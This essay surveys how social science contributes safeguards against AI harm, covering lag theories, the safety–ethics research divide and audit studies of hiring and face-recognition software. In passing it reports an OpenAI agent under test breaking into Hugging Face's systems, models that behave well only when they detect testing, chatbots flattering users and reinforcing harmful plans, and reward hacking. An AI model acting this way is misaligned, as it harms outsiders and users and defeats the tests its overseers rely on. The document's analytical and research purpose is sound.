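# Social Science and AI Safeguards: What Has Been Built and Why It Trails Innovation

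## What counts as a safeguard against AI harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do tasks such as writing text, ranking job applications or operating other software. Most learn to do this from large amounts of data rather than from step-by-step instructions, so even their developers cannot foresee everything they will do, and some of what they do harms people. Safeguards against AI harm are the methods, rules and institutions that people use to prevent, detect, limit or remedy that harm. Computer scientists have built many of them, and researchers in economics, psychology, sociology, political science, law and policy have built others, including audits, impact assessments and liability rules.

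Many of the people involved think these safeguards trail the technology. More than 100 people from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which warns that investment in AI's abilities continues to outpace safety efforts. Checking this warning requires settling what counts as a harm and what counts as a safeguard, but researchers disagree about where safety work begins and ends.

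### Harm, hazard and risk

An employer might use AI to rank job applicants, training it on past decisions by managers who tended to pass over people older than fifty. The program may then rank older applicants low even if nobody told it to use age, because graduation dates indicate age. The rejected applicants lose a chance at a job and probably never learn why.

Harm can also arise in conversation. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues report suicides and other incidents involving large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and say the models sometimes reinforced vulnerable people's harmful beliefs and plans. AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, can harm people who have nothing to do with them. In *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, Cameron (2026) reported that in July 2026 an agent being tested at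 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

AI harm is an actual loss to someone's opportunities, health, property or rights to which an AI system contributed. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, uses "harm" only for negative effects that have already occurred and "hazard" for possible future harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A chatbot that agrees with whatever its user writes is a hazard, and harm occurs if a user stops taking medicine because the chatbot agreed that it was useless, and falls ill.

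The distinction matters in practice because people can reduce a hazard without reducing the harm by much. The Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of Hurricane Katrina. Recovery focused on the broken levee and produced a $14.5 billion flood-control system, although depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths.

### When safeguards act

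A useful definition of a safeguard is any method, rule or institution whose purpose is to prevent, detect, limit or repair harm from AI. In the glossary of the safety report, Bengio and colleagues define it a little more narrowly, as "a protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm". That definition is less useful because it leaves out the court that awards damages and the security team that contains a break-in. The Singapore Consensus also points to a wider definition. Its 2026 edition made "societal resilience" a separate research area because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

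Safeguards against AI harm can be sorted by when they apply. Before release, developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, test the finished model and write an impact assessment (a documented forecast of the system's effects). Outsiders can audit the system by testing its behaviour against a stated standard. During use, software can monitor for odd behaviour, and an authorised person can correct or halt the system (human oversight). After harm, the people responsible can report the incident, repair the system and compensate the victims.

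In the hiring case, an auditor could compare how the program ranks equally qualified applicants of different ages before the employer buys it. A recruiter could review rejections while the program is in use, and a rejected applicant could sue. But the auditor may test the program on unusual applications, the recruiter may approve whatever it suggests, and the applicant may never find out that age played a part. Engineers usually address this problem with defence in depth, which means using several independent safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. If the recruiter and the court both rely on the same audit, the safeguards are not independent, and a flaw in the audit can defeat all three.

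However, an AI system can affect outsiders before its release. The OpenAI agent was still in testing when it reached another company's systems, so a safeguard that began only at release would have come too late.

### Technical and social safeguards

A second way to sort safeguards is by what they change. Technical safeguards change the model or the software immediately around it, while social safeguards change rules, incentives, organisations or the behaviour of users.

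| When it acts | Technical examples | Social examples |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Filtering training data; training a model to refuse dangerous requests | Impact assessments; legal duties to allow an audit; public participation in setting rules |
| During use | Monitoring software; limits on which files and networks an agent can reach | Human oversight; teaching users about a system's weaknesses |
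| After harm | Repairing or retraining the model | Incident reports; investigations; liability |

Training a model on human ratings, which developers call reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes this line harder to draw. The model produces several answers to the same request, and people mark which they prefer. The developer then trains a second program, a reward model, to predict those preferences, and adjusts the original model until its answers earn high predicted scores. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *What Is AI Safety?* that this is useful because, for complex language tasks, people find it easier to judge whether an answer is good than to write a good one.

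Training a model on human ratings is a technical safeguard because it changes the model, but people determine the content of that change. They choose the raters, write their instructions and decide what to do when raters disagree. If raters prefer answers that flatter them, the model will learn to flatter, which is part of what makes a chatbot dangerous to a user in distress. The developer could address this technically, by changing the training formula, or socially, by choosing different raters and improving their instructions. The distinction between technical and social safeguards therefore describes where an intervention is made but is a poor guide to the expertise it needs.

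Researchers use the word "sociotechnical" for the view that a system's behaviour results from both the technology and the people and organisations around it. The view also appears in official documents. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) quotes the US National Institute of Standards and Technology describing AI systems as "inherently socio-technical in nature".

### What each discipline contributes

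Computer scientists design models and the tests for them. Safety engineers bring methods from older industries, such as systems-theoretic process analysis, which identifies how accidents can arise from interactions between parts, people and surroundings even when no part breaks. Psychologists run experiments on users, which can show whether a chatbot changes someone's beliefs or mood and whether a human overseer notices errors. Economists study incentives. A company that does not pay for the harm it causes to outsiders has little financial reason to prevent it.

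Sociologists and scholars of science and technology study what people do with a system once they have it. The Knight First Amendment Institute draws on their work to argue that designers cannot predict every use. For instance, users hold very long conversations with chatbots, which weaken the effect of safety training. Lawyers ask who is legally responsible for such uses. American carmakers must plan for "ordinary abuse" of a vehicle even where the contract forbids it, and a similar duty could apply to chatbot companies.

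Political scientists and students of regulation ask who should have the power to decide. The institute cites Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who found that firms lack the independence to monitor themselves and do not represent the wider public. It also cites Kenneth Bamberger, who showed how corporate routines can filter out the information about risk that a regulator wants. Philosophers work on what counts as a harm and whose values a system should follow.

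### Safety work, capability work and their boundaries

Capability work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems able to do more, while safety work is research and practice meant to reduce harm from AI. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues describe their subject as making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". A single project can be both. An agent that follows instructions reliably is less dangerous and also easier to sell, and the same document names doubts about reliability and security as a leading obstacle to the adoption of agents. Because the definitions depend on purpose, an outsider who has only the published paper will sometimes have to guess which kind of work it describes.

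Researchers also disagree about which harms count. Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that a research project is AI safety research if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. On that definition, harms from the hiring program count as fully as harms from the runaway agent. They found that many safety researchers say they accept something like this definition but concentrate on catastrophes from future systems. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, tie safety to settings without an attacker, which would exclude a criminal's use of an AI system. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* covers criminal use but leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, all of which the 2025 edition addressed.

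A count of "safety research" can thus include or omit the whole hiring case, depending on who is counting. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that such boundaries affect whose work researchers read, who they work with, and which experts take part in public decisions.

### AI ethics and AI safety

The narrower usage reflects a split between two research communities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace "AI safety" to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about threats to human survival. A 2016 research agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned these worries into engineering problems such as reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. "AI ethics" grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the study of science and technology, and its researchers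 mostly examine fairness, accountability and transparency in systems already in use.

Advocates of AI ethics have long complained that AI safety's attention to speculative disasters draws money and talent away from helping people whom AI is hurting now. Advocates of AI safety reply that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" give engineers little to implement.

Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to measure the split between AI safety and AI ethics research. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 44.6% matched only safety keywords, 45.9% only ethics keywords and 9.5% both. Among authors with at least two of the papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same category. When one author worked on safety and the other on ethics, 16.9% of pairs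 were within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

However, 51.0% of those repeat authors had a record that mixed safety and ethics keywords, so pure specialists are a minority among them. The paper also stresses that a few well-connected people hold the two fields together. The top 5% of authors were on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the fields, but the figure was 86.4% with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration would exist in this network without any split.

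*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, March 2026) examined the content of 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including unreviewed papers from laboratories' own websites. A language model scored each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both. 95.4% of papers scored low on both scales, which the researchers call disengagement. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side without debating them, 59 tried to bridge the two fields, and 32 attacked the other field's way of seeing the problem.

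"Disengagement" is a strong word for much of this, since a paper on error rates in facial recognition has no particular reason to discuss runaway agents. The scoring is also rough. On a sample of 272 papers, the researchers' scores at first agreed only modestly with the model's (0.48 and 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and revised some of their judgements, so the higher figures are not an independent check. Still, two teams using different methods found that work across the divide is uncommon.

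Research that connects the fields often concerns human values. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found work on reward models, the technique behind training on human ratings, in about 25% of the bridging papers and 38% of the confrontational ones, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. Some researchers use the technique to ask whose values a system should learn, while others doubt that conflicting values can be combined into one target. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with protecting models against attack or other disturbances, though a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

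### Is a technical agenda enough?

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former acting director of the White House science office, addressed this division in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023. They wrote that the prevailing technical agenda could not adequately address critical questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach could truly limit the dangers of advanced AI. They noted that major companies were reportedly investing in technical safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

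Some technical researchers agree. Casper, a computer scientist and a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, argues that safety is not a property of a model. Even a perfectly obedient model is dangerous in the hands of someone who wants to do damage. On this view, alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend) gets too much attention, partly because it suits AI companies to describe the danger as a problem they can solve themselves.

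The case for technical work is that rules cannot prevent some harms until someone invents a method for doing so. A law can require developers to test their models before release, but Bengio and colleagues write in the safety report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and a model that behaves well only when tested will pass. Models whose weights (the learned numbers that determine their behaviour) are free to download are a harder problem, because anyone can retrain them in private, where developers cannot monitor use or enforce terms of service. The Singapore Consensus identifies careful filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove afterwards. Supporters of work on models also argue that a single change to a model can reduce misuse in many applications built on it.

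This contradicts Lazar and Nelson less than it may seem to. Stanford HAI (2024) describes a November 2023 workshop at Stanford as a conversation between safety and ethics researchers. According to the Stanford McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, Lazar used the workshop to call for deep technical work and an equally robust understanding of incentives and power. From the technical side, Bengio and colleagues concede in the Singapore Consensus that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

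What is missing depends on the harm. For AI-generated sexual abuse imagery, the same document describes the science as comparatively mature and the main constraint as getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. A durable way to remove dangerous biological knowledge from downloadable models is still a research goal. Protecting the distressed chatbot user requires both kinds of work. Developers need quicker ways to find unknown risks before release, and companies need clear internal procedures for passing on a warning when a conversation goes wrong.

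## The claim that institutions lag behind technology

The worry that safeguards trail AI is a recent case of the older claim that institutions change more slowly than technology. The best-known versions of this claim are cultural lag, from sociology; the Collingridge dilemma, from the study of technology; and the pacing problem, from law. Writers often treat them as the same idea, but they explain the delay differently and so imply different remedies.

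### Cultural lag

The American sociologist William F. Ogburn set out the idea of cultural lag in 1922. He separated material culture, such as machines, houses and raw materials, from adaptive culture, the customs, laws and forms of government through which people adjust to those things. Material conditions usually change first, and the old customs stay in place, sometimes for many years, though they suit the new conditions less well than the old. Ogburn did not call this a universal law, and he allowed that people with enough foresight could adapt in advance.

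Ogburn's main test was compensation for accidents at work in the United States. On farms and in workshops with simple tools, accidents were few, and an injured worker could sue whoever had been negligent. Machines made accidents common. Ogburn estimated 3,500 deaths in 1870 by applying the fatal accident rate of the 1910s, roughly one per thousand, to the approximately 3.5 million men who worked in industrial jobs that year. From this he judged that the country had needed compensation laws by sometime between 1850 and 1870. No state had a general scheme in force before 1910, and most industrial states had one by 1915, so he put the lag at about half a century.

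Meanwhile, from 1837 in England and 1841 in the United States, judges developed the rule that an employer owed an injured worker nothing if a fellow worker had caused the accident. Part of the "lag" was the law changing in employers' favour. Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884, so a shortage of ideas does not explain the delay. One of Ogburn's own explanations was that all of society had to agree to a change that only one class needed.

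The claim's weak point is the date the lag starts, because someone has to decide when the law should have changed. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, critics attacked cultural lag as subjective, but it stayed popular because it let social scientists appear impartial while they took sides. Anyone who measures a gap between AI and its safeguards must also judge when a safeguard was due.

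### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, asked in 1980 why people so often fail to control technology. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, reconstructs his argument. To avoid a technology's harmful effect, people must know that the effect exists or will occur, and be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but do not know what to change (the information problem). Later they know, but change has become slow and expensive (the power problem). Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes Collingridge's summary of the information problem: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen."

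Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908 it was easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the effects of exhaust fumes or leaded petrol. By the time those effects were obvious, other technologies depended on the car, so changing the car meant changing them too.

Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless and advised people to make "corrigible" decisions, whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to undo. Croy objects that following this advice requires the forecasts Collingridge had given up on. Corrigibility costs money, and a carmaker who cannot foresee air pollution cannot tell how much to spend on being able to fix it. Croy adds that ignorance comes in degrees, since people could forecast the effects of an electric car in 1990 much better than those of any car in 1908. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of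 control* (2018), found that researchers often cite the dilemma but engage less with the remedies, which include keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones.

Since 1980, industrial democracies have managed many technological risks better than the dilemma suggests, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article about environmental and safety regulation. Some technologies were new but did harm in familiar ways, for example through pollutants that chemists already understood. The risks of nuclear power and civil aviation were poorly understood but tightly controlled, because a small number of competent organisations ran the systems and strict safety rules met little political opposition. Control was hardest where the cause of harm was newly discovered, where effects depended on how people used a technology, or where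 one name covered many different technologies (AI is one of the article's examples).

### The pacing problem

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described the pacing problem as "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation" in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018). *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (Marchant, 2011) argued that technology is accelerating while law is, if anything, slowing down, because legislatures are often deadlocked, regulation becomes rigid and courts take a long time. This leaves some problems under outdated rules and others without meaningful oversight.

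In 2001, a US appeals court had to judge Microsoft's conduct of six years earlier. The judges remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". Technology Liberation Front (2018), a technology policy blog, quotes the bioethicist Wendell Wallach, who thinks there has always been a pacing problem, with institutions lagging behind technology, but worries that the pace has now increased.

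Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, makes the complaint more precise by dividing it into four legal problems:

- A new technology may need a special law, perhaps to restrict it or to encourage it.
- Lawyers may be uncertain how an existing rule applies.
- An existing rule may cover too much or too little.
- A rule may rest on an assumption that is no longer true.

The claim that "the law" lags behind technology does not identify which institution should act. For example, if an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, it is uncertain whether US hacking law applies, because that law punishes people who intentionally enter a system without permission, and nobody may have intended what the agent did. A court could settle that question without a new statute. But if no existing rule requires companies to contain their agents during testing, only a legislature or a regulator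 can create one.

### An example: social media and young users

Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in 2006, and by the early 2020s nearly all American teenagers used social media. Parents and doctors worried about lost sleep, bullying and depression. Since December 2025 Australia has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts.

Ogburn's method would measure the time between the need for a rule and its arrival. Australia's lag was nineteen years if the need dates from 2006, or thirteen if it dates from 2012, when many teenagers had begun to carry smartphones. Some psychologists doubt that social media harms most teenagers, so in their view there may have been no lag.

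In 2006, a government facing Collingridge's dilemma could have demanded age checks from a few young companies, but it had almost no evidence about how their products would affect children. By 2025 there was much more evidence, although researchers still argued about it. But the platforms had billions of users and large advertising businesses, and many teenagers used them to run their friendships and school clubs. Better forecasting would have helped in 2006, but by 2025 the harder task was to overcome resistance and habit.

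A lawyer concerned with pacing would look at the existing rules. The US Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in 1998, six years before Facebook existed. The act requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from a child under 13. It protects a twelve-year-old's data but does nothing about a video feed that keeps a fourteen-year-old awake. Congress acted early but on a different problem, so in Bennett Moses's terms the rule covers too little.

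### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report calls the modern form of Collingridge's problem the "evidence dilemma." Policymakers who act on thin evidence may adopt rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, people may be harmed first, and some protective measures may no longer be possible. Collingridge worried about technologies becoming entrenched as industries grew around them. The report puts more weight on the chance that AI's abilities will jump before researchers can study the effects. For instance, a two-year study of teenagers who talk to a companion chatbot might finish after the company has replaced the model.

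Andrews observes in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that legislators and officials often want evidence of harm before they act. The 2025 edition of the safety report described two partial solutions. A government or company can decide in advance what measures to take if particular evidence appears, such as a test result showing that a model gives real help to someone building a weapon. Governments can also require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it, so that missing evidence delays the developer rather than the regulator. Both approaches depend on good tests, which is a serious limitation if models can detect when they are being tested.

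### Differential technological development

Another proposed answer is to change the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this differential technological development in 2002.

Suppose researchers will eventually produce both a downloadable model with detailed knowledge of how to make pathogens and a reliable way to remove such knowledge. Society is safer if the removal method comes first, even if both arrive within the same ten years. Funders can influence the order by paying for protective research, and laboratories can hold back results that would mainly help attackers. Engineers can also look for a safer technology that does the same job as a dangerous one.

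This requires less foresight than a full forecast, because a funder only needs to judge which of two technologies should come first. Even that can be difficult, as when safety researchers helped develop training on human ratings, which also made chatbots much more useful as products. Holding back a dangerous technology may also fail because a competitor builds it anyway. Protective research is easier to start because one funder can pay for it without anyone else's agreement.

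### The gap argument

Together these ideas yield the argument that people usually have in mind when they say that safeguards trail AI. It has four premises:

1. AI's abilities grow fast.
2. Safeguards grow more slowly.
3. The amount of harm depends on the distance between them.
4. Reacting after harm has occurred is too late.

If all four are true, there is a strong case for speeding up safeguards, slowing down AI, or both. A difference in speed alone does not make that case. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of cars. Millions of Americans were driving before anyone started to clean up the exhaust, but regulation eventually caught up. The same article warns that this pattern counts as a success only where the environment can absorb the harm without sudden collapse or irreversible damage.

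Whether a reaction comes too late therefore depends on how far the harm can be undone. Nobody can reverse a suicide or recall a spreading pathogen. An employer can retrain a biased hiring program and a court can award damages, but neither gives rejected applicants back the years they might have spent in the job. People also sometimes act before any harm occurs. In the 1970s, biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, while experts assessed the risk, then resumed them under tighter laboratory rules. No catastrophe followed, though *Social Control of Technological Risks* leaves open whether that was due to good management or luck.

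The premise that harm depends on the distance between AI's abilities and its safeguards needs care, because it treats the two as points on one scale. A model that gets better at proving theorems may need no new safeguards, but better skill at finding software flaws may call for several. A useful measure would compare each dangerous ability with the safeguards meant for it. It would also have to account for how widely people use the ability. Extent of use is why researchers who regard AI as a normal technology expect institutions to have more time.

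### Do existing laws already cover AI?

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) rejects the call to prepare the law for AI. Dickinson argues that the most powerful tools for governing new technology are the general rules of the common law, which judges have built up case by case. In this account, new technologies repeatedly cause wonder and then fear, and legislators respond with special rules that protect established companies, discourage experiment and displace older principles.

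Much existing law already applies to AI. A company that uses a chatbot to cheat its customers may be committing fraud, and one that carelessly releases a dangerous product may be liable for negligence. In 2025 a US federal court let job applicants aged 40 and over sue together under a 1967 statute, alleging that screening software from the company Workday discriminated by age.

Social media gives Dickinson's argument some further support. In 1996 Congress passed a special law, Section 230, that protects websites from liability for much of what their users post. American families later sued social media companies under the ordinary rules on negligence and defective products, and in 2023 a federal judge held that Section 230 barred some of their claims. Without Section 230, the general law might have covered more of them.

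But a law can apply to a harm and still do little for the people who suffer it. Negligence law covered factory accidents throughout the period that Ogburn studied. Yet New York's labour department investigated 902 accidents that had left workers temporarily disabled and found that 44% of the workers had received no compensation. Lawsuits were slow and expensive, and employers had strong defences. Similarly, a job applicant who never learns why a program rejected them can make little use of age discrimination law. Those who think existing law is enough need to show both that it applies and that victims can use it.

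### Does technology drive the law?

Bennett Moses objects to the image of a race between law and technology because it assumes that each has a measurable stage of progress. The same objection applies to any attempt to express the gap as a single number. Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, goes further and rejects the pacing problem as a form of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops independently and forces society to change.

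Jones tested the idea that some technologies have features so exceptional that they require new law. If that were true, existing law should fail wherever people adopt the technology, and legislators or courts should then replace it. Jones examined the printing press, photography, computers, drones and the internet, and found wide variation between countries and periods. On this view, lawyers and officials decide whether a technology counts as new, and they often have a stake in the answer. Scholars who propose a legal fix for each new invention accept that they will always be late. The legal scholar Jack Balkin, whom Kaminski (2023) quotes, likewise warns against looking for a technology's "essential qualities", because people keep finding new uses for it.

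Companies choose which AI abilities to develop and when to release them, and laws on copyright, liability and public funding affect those choices. Talk of a race can make these decisions seem inevitable. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* points out that specialists generally think society shapes technology, while nearly every influential American who discusses AI presents it as in some way out of control.

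However, the gap argument does not require determinism. Bennett Moses had already noted that nobody needed a law about vehicles on fixed tracks before railways were possible, so some legal needs follow from inventions. The variation Jones found is also compatible with delay. Germany introduced workers' compensation about thirty years before most American states, although both countries had industrial machinery. Technology did not determine the date in either country, but American workers still went without this protection for those decades. If politics caused the delay, different political choices could have shortened it.

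### Can delay be useful?

Some delay gives people time to learn. *Against Cyberlaw*, an article that opposes treating internet law as a separate field, argues that law tends to grow out of accumulated experience and that people who try to define the law of the future can easily get it wrong. An early mistake may also be hard to remove. In 1958, when scientists thought that few substances caused cancer in animals, Congress banned any food additive found to do so. Scientists soon had evidence that at least half of all chemicals might cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Courts refused to let regulators exempt trivial risks, and Congress did not update the rule until 1996.

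Waiting to regulate is useful only if someone is collecting evidence. Regulators could deal with smog partly because Arie Haagen-Smit, a scientist in Los Angeles, had worked out in the 1950s how car exhaust produced it. Chatbot companies hold most of the records of how people use their products, so outside researchers may learn little however long a legislature waits, and any harm from the delay falls on users.

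Legislators can learn about a technology without leaving it entirely unregulated. Before deciding whether to restrict a product, they can require companies to report what happens to its users. They can also add a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless they renew it. A mistaken rule would then lapse by default, although a good one could too if the legislature was deadlocked on that date.

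## Audits of AI systems by outside researchers

Outside researchers can gather evidence about an AI system without waiting for a law to require it. Their main tool is the audit, which social scientists developed to detect discrimination by people and later adapted to software.

### From employers to algorithms

In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development used audits to detect racial discrimination in housing. Other researchers later sent employers made-up applications with equal education and experience but different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) summarises the best-known of these experiments, in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Employers called back about 6.5% of applicants with distinctively Black names and 9.7% of those with distinctively White ones. Bertrand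 and Mullainathan had assigned the names at random, so the names must have caused the difference, although a name can suggest income or education as well as race.

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed turning this method on internet platforms. They pointed out that a housing audit estimates how common discrimination is among many landlords, while an audit of an algorithm usually targets one company, which is likely to resist. They described five designs:

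- In a code audit, researchers read the algorithm itself. In 1984 US regulators made airline reservation systems disclose how they ranked flights, after American Airlines had built one that put its own flights first. But published code can help spammers, and some bad behaviour appears only when the code meets particular data.
- In a non-invasive user audit, researchers ask people what a platform showed them. Memories are unreliable, and the answers rarely reveal why two people saw different things.
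- In a scraping audit, a program sends a platform many queries and records the results. Without random assignment, researchers again struggle to identify causes.
- In a sock puppet audit, programs pose as users who differ in one respect, such as gender. This is closest to the original experiments, but it feeds false data to the platform.
- In a crowdsourced audit, paid or volunteer testers take the place of the programs.

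Sandvig and colleagues preferred the crowdsourced audit, largely because US hacking law seemed to forbid automated access that a website's terms of service prohibited. Sandvig and other researchers later challenged that law in court. In 2020 a federal judge held that it did not make breaking such terms for research a crime, though a company can still close a researcher's account.

Most audits of language models resemble sock puppet audits. Researchers send the model matched requests through the programming interface that developers sell so that other software can use the model. This avoids an ethical objection to the original experiments, that they wasted employers' time, and allows far more tests. However, the researchers do not observe real hiring decisions. They usually test a general-purpose model with instructions they wrote themselves, and an employer's screening product may behave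 differently.

### An audit step by step

Gao and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, is a good example because its arithmetic is simple. They first chose a harm to test for, that screening software might reject Black applicants it would have accepted under a White name. That choice determined the groups to compare and the outcome to measure, which was an invitation to a phone interview.

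Next they built matched inputs by creating four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one.

The researchers told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to one applicant at a time. They set its randomness to zero, so identical applications should always get the same answer.

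The researchers then compared selection rates. In most pairs, the model gave both applicants the same answer. It accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference is 510 pairs out of 24,024, a gap of 2.12 percentage points.

Finally, they tested whether chance could explain the gap. If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs with different answers should divide about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split. With *b* pairs favouring one group and *c* favouring the other, the test statistic is

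(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so a value of 186 almost rules out chance. The four pairs for each advertisement are not fully independent, because they concern the same job. Gao and colleagues therefore redrew whole advertisements at random 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

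An auditor who tests many models needs a stricter threshold for statistical significance. With fourteen independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 51%.

### The impact ratio

Because an employer's real applicants do not come in matched pairs, auditors checking its records often calculate the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. New York City's audit law uses this measure.

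Suppose a screening program considers 200 men and invites 100 to interview, a selection rate of 50%. It also considers 120 women and invites 42, a rate of 35%. The impact ratio for women is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.70. Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, reprints an article by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus that explains the "80% rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Under this rule, every group's impact ratio should be at least 0.8. The program would have met the rule by inviting 48 women instead of 42.

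The same gap between two groups can pass or fail the 80% rule, depending on how high their callback rates are. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, the rates were 6.5% and 9.7%, so the ratio was 0.67, which fails. If employers had called back 50% of one group and 53.2% of the other, the gap would still have been 3.2 percentage points, but the ratio would have been 0.94, which passes. Small samples can also produce a low ratio by chance. And because real applicants differ in their qualifications, a low ratio is a reason to investigate, not proof that the program treated equally qualified people differently.

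### *Gender Shades* and its follow-up

When a program's task has a right answer, auditors can compare error rates instead of selection rates. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) did this for software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that labelled faces in photographs as male or female. They suspected that existing tests hid errors, because about 80% of the people in one standard set of photographs and 86% in another had lighter skin.

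Buolamwini and Gebru assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point medical scale, which they reduced to "lighter" and "darker". The three programs classified gender correctly for 88% to 94% of the faces. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women were 21% of the sample and accounted for more than 60% of each program's errors.

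Unlike the matched applications, these photographs differed in more than skin type and gender. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so picture quality might have explained some of the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison using only the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and showed people with a wide range of skin types. The pattern remained, and all of Microsoft's errors on these portraits were on darker-skinned women.

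In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) checked whether naming the companies had made a difference. Within seven months of the original audit, all three had released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found error rates for darker-skinned women of 31.4% and 22.5%, respectively.

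The contrast suggests that publicity pushed the named companies to improve. The evidence is not conclusive, since nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's software earlier, and it may have been improving too. The follow-up also used the same faces, which were available to the companies, so some of the gain might not carry over to other photographs. Still, seven months is fast compared with the half-century American workers waited for accident compensation. The companies could fix this problem by changing their own products, without a new law.

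### The health-care algorithm

Bias can also come from what developers design software to predict. Many US health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product of this kind. A large hospital's records gave the researchers unusually good access to the software's inputs and risk scores, and to the later health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

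The hospital automatically selected patients whose scores were in the top 3%. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

The software did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs over the coming year, using cost as a stand-in for need because sicker people usually cost more. Its predictions were accurate, and patients with the same score later cost roughly the same whatever their race. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors kept some Black patients from getting care.

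Suppose two patients each have four chronic illnesses, but one costs less to treat because she cannot get time off work to see specialists. A program that predicts costs correctly must give her a lower score, so she is less likely to get extra help. Improving the program's cost predictions would make its scores reflect her lack of care more closely.

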